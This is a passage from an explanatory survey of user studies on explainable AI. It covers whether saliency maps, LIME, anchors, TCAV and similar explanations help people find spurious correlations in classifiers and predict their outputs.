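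In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the task and added the missing controls. They used a similar set of photographs and a new group of about 30 people for each condition. In each of three sessions, participants studied pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for new pictures without any explanation. Six groups studied with saliency maps, with a different method for each group. Another group had no explanations, and one had heatmaps of whatever stands out to the eye, which carry no information about the model.

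| What people studied with | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Uninformative heatmap | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Least useful method by the last session (Gradient × Input) | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Most useful method (Grad-CAM) | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

More practice without explanations helped a little, but good explanations helped far more. This result supports the conclusion of the 2016 study, though Colin and colleagues did not test LIME and measured prediction instead of trust.

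The benefit disappeared in a harder task. Colin and colleagues used images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and a strong model had misclassified half of them. By the last session, people without explanations correctly predicted the model's answers 58.8% of the time, while the six groups given saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model, scored between 54.1% and 62.6%. This task had no simple cue like the snow, and people could not work out from the highlighted areas what the model had got wrong.

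*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which retells these experiments, concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the results only partly support this. By the last session, people given the uninformative heatmaps were scoring ten points lower than people with no explanation on the ImageNet task, and less than two points lower on the husky task. In a third task, on types of leaf, people with the heatmaps did slightly better.

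### Is this model ready to sell?

Spotting a pattern is different from deciding what to do about a model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breed and a saliency map, and rated whether the model was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

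The study had five conditions. The first used a sound model, the second used a model with random values in its last layer, and the third used a model trained on random labels. The fourth tested the sound model on dog breeds that were not in its training data. The fifth used a model trained on pictures in which each breed always had the same background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a canyon for beagles.

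People firmly rejected the models with random values or labels, and the one facing unknown breeds, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They couldn't do this with the background model. Its test pictures had the same backgrounds as its training pictures, so its mistakes did not show, and the saliency map was the main clue. The average ratings depended on which method drew the map:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
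|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relied on background | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

All three methods score each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the model's output. SmoothGrad averages these scores over noisy copies of the picture, and Integrated Gradients adds them up over copies that brighten in steps from black to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied on the predictions. That conclusion is a little too strong for two of the methods, because people who saw their maps rated the background model more than 1.5 points below the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, however, people rated it slightly above the sound one. With each method, most people said the map did not highlight the part they expected, but some of them still recommended the model. The study had no group without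 maps, so it can't show how people would have rated the background model from its predictions alone.

The maps did point to the background, at least in a related test without people. Adebayo and colleagues trained a model on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. The model could then sort pictures of only sky or bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tried, including LIME, gave the background substantial weight.

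### When nobody mentions the flaw

In real use, people don't know whether a model has a flaw or what flaw to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, gave 200 people a similar task with dog breeds and told only one group about possible spurious signals. About half of the participants had trained a model before.

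They tested SmoothGrad and two other kinds of explanation. Influence functions rank the training pictures by how much each affected a prediction. TCAV measures how strongly a concept, such as stripes, pushes the model towards a class, and the user must supply example pictures of the concept. A control group saw only predictions. These are the median ratings on the same five-point scale:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
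|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, none of the three kinds of explanation led people to reject the faulty model. Each did lower its rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop, so people had some doubts. With influence functions, though, people also rated the sound model 3, which suggests they were cautious about both models and couldn't tell them apart.

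The warning helped only with TCAV, where the faulty model's median rating fell to 2. With SmoothGrad, it did not change the medians. People who got the warning but no explanation still gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, so knowing that a flaw might exist did not help them find it. Medians are coarse, and each comes from only some of the 200 participants, so one-step differences in the table deserve little weight.

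However, TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. In a separate test on hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model to use a hospital's tag as a sign that a child had not reached puberty. TCAV detected this when they tested the tag itself, but when they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly from a sound model's.

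### When the explanation misses the flaw or invents one

People can find a flaw only if the explanation shows it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on X-rays and dog pictures with three spurious signals: a tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they added the signal to pictures that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it then moved more than 85% of those pictures to the class associated with the signal.

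They then scored how similar each saliency map was to an ideal map that marked only the signal. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, and scores above 0.75 are high. On the hand X-rays, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag but only between 0.13 and 0.21 for the blur, although the models depended on both. Unlike the tag, which is in one place, the blur affects everything around the hand, much like the sepia tone that LIME cannot represent.

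The maps also produced false alarms. When the researchers put the tag on dog pictures and ran a model that did not rely on the tag, the maps still matched the "only the tag" ideal with scores of 0.73 to 0.81. A tester would have wrongly concluded that the model relied on the tag.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained models to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it didn't help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks. Only models trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark, and their score on a standard accuracy measure (AUROC) fell from 92 to 79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

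All five attribution methods tested highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of model. Watermarked areas received about twice the average importance, even for models trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful or useless clue in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any model, produced similar pictures.

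This casts doubt on some well-known successes. In 2019, other researchers used one of these methods to discover that a horse classifier relied on a photographer's watermark. The classifier did rely on it, but Clark and colleagues argue that the method might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had ignored it. Clark and colleagues did not test LIME, which removes patches and measures the effect on the output, so their result may not apply to it.

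*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more hopeful view, arguing that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It measures how much the explanations of faulty models differ from those of sound models. This shows whether the explanations contain a trace of the flaw, but a tester who has only one model has no sound version to compare it with.

### Seeing the flaw and not minding it

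An explanation that clearly shows a flaw helps people spot it only if they recognise it as a flaw. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, with a simulated AI system's verdict on whether each scene was dangerous. The explanation was a set of five other pictures that the system supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, that meant the system was using the background, which was irrelevant to the danger.

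An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the system would fail on new pictures. They still rated the system no lower when the background stayed the same (55.0 on a scale from 0 to 100) than when it varied (53.6), and the difference was not significant. Of the participants, 40 were indifferent, 14 preferred the same background and 5 preferred it to vary. When the pictures differed in the person's distance from the tracks, which does matter, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same.

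Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question, whether each feature matters for danger, and ignored the background because it doesn't. The participants were not railway experts, and they were asked how well the system had done its job, not directly whether it had a fault. But the repeated backgrounds were more obvious than most real flaws would be. For example, a real system might show only sunny scenes, and few people would notice the weather.

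Extra information can also distract people from a flaw. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) found that fewer people noticed a model's race and gender bias when they saw more details about the model that were accurate but irrelevant.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a model for using a pattern that is unfamiliar but valid. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that unusual behaviour in a medical model may be clinically sound but rarely used, so domain experts often have to inspect it. A crowd worker can tell that "Posting" is irrelevant to religion, but would not know whether a faint texture in an X-ray matters.

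### From a suspicion to a test

LIME revealed the model's reliance on snow because its patches could show snow, the method gave those patches weight, and the students knew that snow was irrelevant. The blur was hard to catch because it barely showed in the saliency maps. The railway backgrounds were clearly visible, but most participants did not treat them as a problem. Prior suspicion matters most with methods like TCAV, where the user has to choose what to test, but with saliency maps it also affects which pictures people examine. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a model relies on a tag to take pictures containing the tag and generate explanations for the class associated with it.

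But a person who already suspects that a model relies on the tag has a better test: pasting the tag onto other X-rays and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this method, without explanations, to establish which of their models were faulty. Explanations are therefore most valuable for finding flaws nobody had thought of, which is also where people have had the least success with them. A sensible way to use an explanation is to form a guess from it and then test the guess on the model.

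*UNMASK* (2026) automates this kind of check for text classifiers. For each candidate cue, such as the word "Posting", it collects training texts that contain the cue but belong to a different class from the one the cue suggests. It then compares two rates:

r_present = the share of those texts that the model wrongly assigns to the cue's class

r_absent = the same share among comparable texts without the cue

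If the first rate is significantly higher, the model is probably relying on the cue, and the next step is to test altered versions of the texts. This screening step requires exceptions in the data. Only 1% of the training posts with "Posting" were about Christianity, so there are few exceptions to count. The training photographs in the wolf experiment included no huskies in snow, so a tester would have had to find or make such a picture.

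## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

In their 2018 paper on anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues treat predicting a model's output as the core of understanding it. They argue that people who confidently predict what a model will do but are often wrong hardly understand it. Testing predictions also has a practical advantage over asking people whether they understand, because each prediction is either right or wrong.

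In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed the two tests that most researchers now use, forward and counterfactual simulation. In their version of the counterfactual test, people edit an input to try to change the model's output. Other researchers make the edit themselves and ask people to predict the result, a version that is easier to run with many participants.

### Four ways to spoil the test

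In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tried to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions of what a model will do. Their design has four controls, and each rules out one way to score well without understanding the model.

Participants were never asked to predict the model's output for a case whose explanation they had seen. LIME's display includes the surrogate's predicted probability, so they could otherwise have read the answer off the screen. In the counterfactual test, they saw an explanation for the original input and predicted the model's output for an edited version.

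The researchers measured how well people predicted the model's behavior without explanations. Anyone who studies a few examples of a model's predictions will learn some of its patterns, and without this baseline, the researchers would have credited the explanations with that learning.

Hase and Bansal tested people on equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions. Their text model was about 81% accurate, so without this balancing, a person who knew nothing about the model but judged every review correctly would have predicted about 81% of its answers. Balancing cuts that person's score to 50%. For the same reason, half of the edits in the counterfactual test changed the model's prediction.

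Finally, the researchers made participants answer every question. If participants can skip questions, an explanation that covers very few cases can look excellent, because they answer only those cases.

### What Hase and Bansal found

Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics took part, some of them twice. They completed 39 usable tests and gave 2,166 responses. Some tests used short extracts from film reviews, which a network classified as positive or negative. Others used census records, from which a network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

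In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the output for the same new cases again. They could not look at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, the explanations stayed on screen.

Each test used one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, decision boundary, prototype, or a composite of the other four. Decision boundary explanations show a short series of edits to an input that leads to the opposite prediction. The prototype method is a separate network that classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one.

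The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns contain the same responses as the first two, grouped by test instead of by data.

| | Reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
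| Anchors | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. LIME helped with census records (p = .014) and prototypes helped in the counterfactual test (p = .032). Both estimates are very imprecise. For example, the true gain from LIME could be from about 2 to 20 points.

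The two results also look weaker given how many comparisons the study made. If no method had any effect and the ten tests on the two kinds of data were independent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value of .014 or lower is about 13%. For the ten tests in the other two columns, the chance of at least one p-value of .032 or lower is about 28%. The Bonferroni correction, which is common and strict, divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests, giving .005 for ten tests. Neither result meets that threshold, and neither passes a more lenient correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries.

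The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real benefit, so its results don't show that the explanations were useless. Anchors, for example, may have raised accuracy on census records by nearly 14 points or lowered it by nearly 4. Hase and Bansal urge caution for this reason.

Everyone saw the explanations on the second attempt, so any benefit from trying again would count as a benefit of the explanations. The benefit from trying again was probably small, because several of the changes were close to zero or negative.

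### The "bittersweet film"

Explanations can fail even when people read them properly, as one item from the counterfactual test shows. The model classed this review as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." People had to predict whether it would still do so after the review was changed to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." It did not, and only 7 of 13 people got this right after seeing explanations, which is about chance.

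Anyone who used LIME's explanation as intended would have wrongly predicted no change. Its formula started from a baseline of 0.91 and gave weights smaller than 0.04 to five words, including all three that the edit replaced. Without those three words, the formula still gives at least 0.83, which is firmly positive.

The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", which means that the model almost always predicts "positive" for reviews like this one that contain the word. The edited review no longer contains it, so the anchor doesn't apply, and a careful reader would conclude nothing from it. But someone might mistakenly think the prediction depends on "bittersweet" and so correctly guess that it would flip.

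The other two methods gave people no way to tell whether "teary" would make the review negative. The decision boundary explanation showed that replacing "bittersweet" with "sappy" would do so, which was a different edit. The prototype was praise for another film, with no important words marked.

Explanations did better on another item. The model classed "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME correctly attributed this to "funny" and "moment". The edit kept both words and replaced "sucks" with the equally negative "bothers", so anyone relying on LIME would expect the prediction to stay the same. Among people who saw LIME or prototypes, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

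A program chose the replacement words, so neither edited review is something a critic would write. Hase and Bansal defend such items by arguing that a model will respond to odd inputs in some way, and people may want to know how. But testing people on these items reveals little about how well they would predict the model on real reviews.

### Letting people say "I don't know"

A reader who saw that the "bittersweet" anchor did not apply still had to guess. Ribeiro and colleagues had let people decline to answer in their own user test two years earlier.

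They had first tried the idea on simulated users. A program that applied each LIME explanation to every new case was right 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the data and the model. A program that used anchors only where they applied was right at least 93% of the time, but the average anchor covered only 1% to 29% of cases.

The human test had 26 students with some training in machine learning. They looked through ten predictions by a model, then predicted its output for new cases before and after seeing explanations. One task used census records, another used records of released prisoners, and in the other two a model answered questions about a picture. The students were told to answer only if they were very confident. The table shows how often their answers were right, with the share of questions they answered in brackets.

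| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% (79.6%) | 68.3% (89.2%) | 100% (43.1%) |
| Reoffending | 83.1% (63.5%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 97.8% (24.6%) |
| Questions about picture 1 | 61.5% (39.8%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 93.0% (31.9%) |
| Questions about picture 2 | 68.4% (30.8%) | 76.3% (54.2%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |

Students with an anchor were almost always right when they answered, and they knew when not to answer. They also took about half as long as students with LIME. But students with LIME answered more questions correctly overall in all four tasks, if we multiply the share of questions they answered by the share of those answers that were right. For income, this gives about 61% with LIME and 43% with an anchor. Which explanation is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A loan officer who can pass a doubtful case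 to a colleague would probably prefer the anchor.

The test lacked two of Hase and Bansal's controls. People could skip questions, which favours narrow explanations. The cases were chosen at random, not balanced by whether the model was right, so people may have predicted some of the model's answers correctly by guessing the truth. The results also varied a good deal. With a second explanation, LIME users' scores rose from 68.3% to 89.9% on income, slightly above anchor users' scores, but fell from 98.1% to 72.9% on reoffending.

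### When people can read the model itself

LIME and anchors only approximate a model, so when a reader predicts the model's output wrongly, the fault may lie with the explanation or with the reader. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ruled out a faulty explanation by using a model simple enough to show in full. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance.

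The model was a linear formula for the price of apartments in New York. Some people got a version with two features, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others got a version with eight features. Within each group, half saw the formula and half saw only its output. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions almost always gave the same price, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

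In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. Showing the formula didn't help when it had eight features. In a later analysis of the same data, people who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worse than those who saw no formula.

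Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula followed its prices no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. They lost accuracy by departing from the model's prices, which were better than their own adjusted estimates.

The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, because it adds the same amount for each bathroom however few bedrooms there are. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who saw a black box, even though the formula showed the reason for the error.

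Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the strange layout. People with the black box seem to have noticed it and wrongly assumed that the model would take it into account. They had a worse mental model of the formula and guessed too low when predicting the model's price, but they then gave a more sensible price themselves.

The effect did not appear in the third experiment, where people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, where people no longer guessed the model's output, so those guesses cannot be the whole cause. In the same experiment, a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the effect. This fits distraction as an explanation, but the warning also told people to take the layout into account, so it may have worked as an instruction.

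Other forms of explanation may not change people's decisions much either. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave 286 people 14 multiple-choice questions, with suggestions from a virtual agent that was wrong five times. People saw either no explanation or one of seven types, including decision trees, counterfactuals and feature importance. They rated some types as explaining more than others, but the type did not significantly affect how many questions they got right or how often they accepted the agent's advice.

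This study did not test prediction. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and told people that a different agent was advising them on each question, so they had no single system to learn. With about 36 people in each group, the study could also have missed modest differences.

### How people turn an explanation into a prediction

Two studies from 2026 looked at the reasoning behind people's answers. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 students to think aloud as they predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. The network's answers appeared only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so students couldn't rely on knowing which mushrooms are poisonous. The students saw global surrogates, either a list of weights or a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests).

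Some students given weights did rough arithmetic, multiplying the larger weights by the values and adding the results. Others ignored the numbers and remembered only directions, such as high alcohol pointing to Type 2. Students given a tree followed its branches. The counterfactual task, in which students had to change one value so that the network would change its answer, was harder. Some worked backwards through the sum or moved a value across one of the tree's thresholds, while others repeated a change they had made before.

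The researchers then tested 340 people online. Neither form of explanation was better throughout:

- With the tree on screen, people predicted 78.7% of the network's answers for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. Without it, they got 63.9% for both.
- People who had learned from weights did about equally well with and without them. On wine, they predicted 72.3% of answers from memory, well ahead of people who had learned from the tree.
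- On mushrooms, people with the weights on screen managed only 65.6%, well behind people with the tree.

These results leave open whether people had learned about the network or only about the surrogate. The researchers chose cases so that the two agreed 90% of the time, so only about four of the 40 questions could distinguish a person who understood the network from one who had memorized the surrogate. Everyone also saw explanations, so the study can't show how well people would have done with examples alone.

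The counterfactual task is more revealing because a change counted as correct only if the network itself gave a different answer. On wine, people given weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for people given the tree. Those with the tree made smaller changes, probably because they were aiming for its thresholds, but the network may switch at a different point. For example, someone who raises a wine's alcohol from 10.9% to just over the tree's threshold of 11% has followed the explanation correctly but may not have changed the network's answer.

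### Reading the bars or knowing the model

A second study, *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), tested people with the explanation on screen and again with it hidden. The explanations were local attributions from LIME or SHAP, drawn as bars that pointed towards one answer or the other. In interviews, all the students who saw these bars ended up adding them up, often only the longest ones, and choosing the side with the larger total.

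This works because an attribution divides the model's output among the features, so adding the pieces back together gives roughly the output. It is the same leak that Hase and Bansal closed by never testing people on a case they had seen explained. Among the 335 people who took the test online, those with bars predicted far more of the model's answers than those who had only ever seen examples. Hiding the bars wiped out that advantage on the forest data and reduced it on the other two sets:

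| Data | Bars on screen | Bars hidden | Never saw bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest type | 94.7% | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| Wine quality | 83.8% | 66.7% | 61.3% |
| Income | 85.8% | 79.7% | 68.4% |

On the forest data, people had learned to read the chart, but the test gave no evidence that they had learned anything about the model. On the wine and income data, people who had trained with bars still predicted the model's output better than those who had trained without them, which suggests that they had learned something about the model.

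*CoAX* describes this lasting benefit as a general trend, but only one of its six pairwise comparisons between people who had trained with bars and people who never saw any is significant. Some of these comparisons involved simpler bars, which showed how much each feature mattered but not which answer it favoured. The significant difference came from the simpler bars on wine, where people scored 69.1% with the bars hidden. These people had to work out from earlier cases which answer each feature favoured, and doing so may have taught them more about the model, but one result out of six is weak evidence.

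The simpler bars also misled some people. One student decided the answer was Type 1 whenever "vinegar taint" mattered more than alcohol, without looking at how much of either the wine contained. Others found the bars confusing and went back to ignoring them.

### What a correct prediction does not prove

People can predict a model correctly without knowing why it gives its answers. A loan officer who remembers that Alex scored 31 can make a good guess about an applicant with a similar record, even if she doesn't know which facts matter. In *CoAX*, a simple program that only compared each new case with the ten training examples predicted the income model's answers better than people who had no explanations. To find out whether the loan officer can do more than compare records, a researcher would have to ask her about applicants who look like Alex but differ in a fact that changes the score,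 or who look quite different but get the same score.

A surrogate creates a similar problem. A test can show whether people have learned the model, rather than the surrogate, only if it includes many cases where the two disagree and people can't see the explanation while they answer. None of these studies met both conditions.

Wrong predictions are also hard to interpret, because people may have understood an explanation and then forgotten it. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples, and people who could follow a decision tree on screen often could not recall it. Forgetting matters little for a loan officer who will always have the explanation in front of her, but much more for a doctor or driver who has to anticipate a system before it acts.

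People who can predict a model's output perfectly may still lack the knowledge to judge whether it is right. Someone could work out the model's exact price for the three-bathroom apartment without knowing that a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom home.

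## What do people conclude from heatmaps, concepts and prototypes?

When LIME explains a prediction about a film review or a loan application, it attaches each weight to a word or a named column, so readers at least know what the weight refers to. An explanation of an image model usually points to a place in the picture. Pixels have no names, so viewers have to work out for themselves what the model detected there.

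### How software draws a saliency map

The simplest saliency maps use the gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if one pixel changed slightly:

saliency of pixel (a, b) = ∂h(x) / ∂x_ab

Here x is the picture and h(x) is the network's score for one class, such as "zebra". The software calculates this value for every pixel and highlights the pixels where it is largest.

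Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed a method that highlights whole regions instead. An image network contains feature maps, which are coarse grids whose cells record how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the last layer that still has this grid form. It gives each one a weight, α, and adds them together:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂h / ∂A_k(i, j)

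heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j))

A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), and Z is the number of cells, so each weight is an average gradient. Suppose one feature map responds to stripes and has a weight of 0.5 for "zebra", while another responds to grass and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with a stripe value of 4 and a grass value of 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so it appears hot. A cell with no stripes and a grass value of 6 gets −1.2, which Grad-CAM replaces with zero. That cell then looks the same on the map as one that had no effect, so viewers can't see that the grass counted against "zebra".

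The grid is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 cells on each side, and the software stretches it to cover the full picture. So a hot area over an animal's head doesn't show whether the ear or the eye mattered.

Viewers also need to know what a map is meant to show. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that one map may show what supports "sports car", while another shows what supports "sports car" over some other class. Someone who mistakes one kind for the other will misread the map, even if the software drew it correctly.

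Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could at least tell which object a map was about. They took photographs containing two kinds of object, drew a map for one kind, and asked 43 crowd workers to identify which. With Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that produces sharp but nearly identical maps for every class, the workers were right 44.4% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Combining it with Grad-CAM raised this to 61.2%. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) gave 200 people a stricter version of the task, in which they could also answer that the map matched neither object.

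Developers have used heatmaps to find real faults. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hair. The network was also misclassifying several female doctors as nurses. The researchers counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. The heatmaps alone could not have established gender bias as the cause, because a face contains much besides signs of gender, so the researchers also needed the errors and the count.

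### Did the network use the picture or the caption?

Been Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people can tell from saliency maps if a network relies on the object in a picture or on its caption. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. For one network, the caption always named the object. For the other three, a random word replaced the correct one in a fixed share of the photographs, up to 100%.

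The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture, even the one whose captions were always right. For cucumbers, some relied more on the caption and others on the picture.

Fifty crowd workers then studied saliency maps from the two extreme networks, one trained with perfect captions and one with random captions. Each worker saw maps from only one network and did six tasks, covering the three kinds of object and two saliency methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were.

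The workers identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one saliency method led people to the right answer, the other did not, so choosing the better method in advance would not have solved the problem.

The 52% is an average over only two networks and three kinds of object, and other cases might have been easier. The workers likely failed because printed words have sharp edges. In their watermark experiment, Clark and colleagues found that saliency methods highlight such marks even when the model ignores them. If that happened here, the workers saw a highlighted caption and reasonably concluded that it mattered.

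### When the place is enough

Saliency maps helped people in two of the three tasks that Colin and colleagues set. In the task with wolves and huskies, most maps showed people the background. For another task, the researchers chose photographs of leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by the leaf's overall shape, so participants needed to notice details such as the veins or the edge.

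After studying five leaves with plain gradient maps, people predicted the model's answers for new leaves 83.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people without maps. By the last session, the group without maps had reached 78.6% and the gradient group was at 82.4%, so these maps may mainly have helped people learn faster. People with SmoothGrad maps kept a larger lead, at 86.3%. The best method depended on the task. Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the huskies but brought no significant benefit for the leaves, while plain gradients were among the least useful for the huskies.

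Maps failed in the task about telling kit foxes from red foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a saliency map shows *where* the important evidence is but not *what* it is. Both species have ears, so if the map highlights them, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responded to their length, shape or colour. With the huskies, the location was enough because viewers could see that the highlighted area was snow.

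They tested this idea with software that estimated how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes would look to a person. Maps were less useful when these regions looked more alike, and the foxes' regions were very similar with every method. Standard fidelity scores did not explain the failure. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only three tasks, which also used different models and kinds of picture.

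We can use this distinction to judge when a saliency map is likely to help. If the map marks the edge of Alex's payslip in red, a viewer can learn something when that edge has a dark strip that genuine payslips lack. But if the model is responding to slightly different spacing between the printed numbers, the map will highlight numbers that look normal to the viewer.

Few recent studies test whether people learn how a model uses the regions highlighted in a heatmap. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, instead asked 65 graduate students whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. Those ratings can't show whether the students could have predicted the model's next classification.

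### TCAV: naming the concept first

Been Kim and colleagues proposed a method that supplies the missing "what". This is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Adebayo and colleagues later used in their dog-breed study. To test how "striped" affects "zebra", for example, it takes these steps:

1. The user collects pictures that show the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures.
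2. The software runs both sets through the network and records the activations, a(x), which are the values inside one chosen layer.
3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction that points from the random pictures towards the striped ones is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each zebra picture, it calculates whether a small step in this direction would raise the network's zebra score.
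5. It reports the share of zebra pictures for which the answer is yes.

In symbols, with h as the part of the network that turns the activations into a zebra score:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

In a layer with only two values, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one zebra picture is (2, −1), then S = 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. S is positive, so the picture counts towards the TCAV score. If 90 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive S, the score is 0.9.

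The score ignores the size of S, so that number doesn't mean that stripes account for 90% of the decision, though it is easy to read it that way. A concept that raises the model's zebra output by a tiny amount for every zebra image gets 1, while one that raises it strongly for half the images and lowers it slightly for the rest gets 0.5.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Been Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures. They discard a concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a spurious result that "dotted" was important for zebras.

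On the caption networks, TCAV's scores matched the results of the tests without captions. The comparison with saliency maps was uneven, because it measured how well people read the maps, while no participant had to interpret TCAV's scores. The experiment therefore showed that TCAV contained the right information, but not that people would understand it.

The researchers showed one doctor TCAV results for a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and when it graded mild cases it gave weight to a type of aneurysm that belongs to a more serious grade. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. This is a plausible use of TCAV by someone who knows the subject, but it was a single conversation, not a test. The dog-breed study tested TCAV on a larger group, but it measured whether people would recommend the model,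 not whether they could say how it worked.

Other concept methods find the concepts automatically, so people also have to recognise what the software has found. *ConEx* (2026) tested this with 58 people, who saw a picture with one highlighted concept and tried to pick the matching one from five candidates. Matching a concept is a first step, but people can do it without knowing how the concept affects the output.

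### When the concept vector misleads

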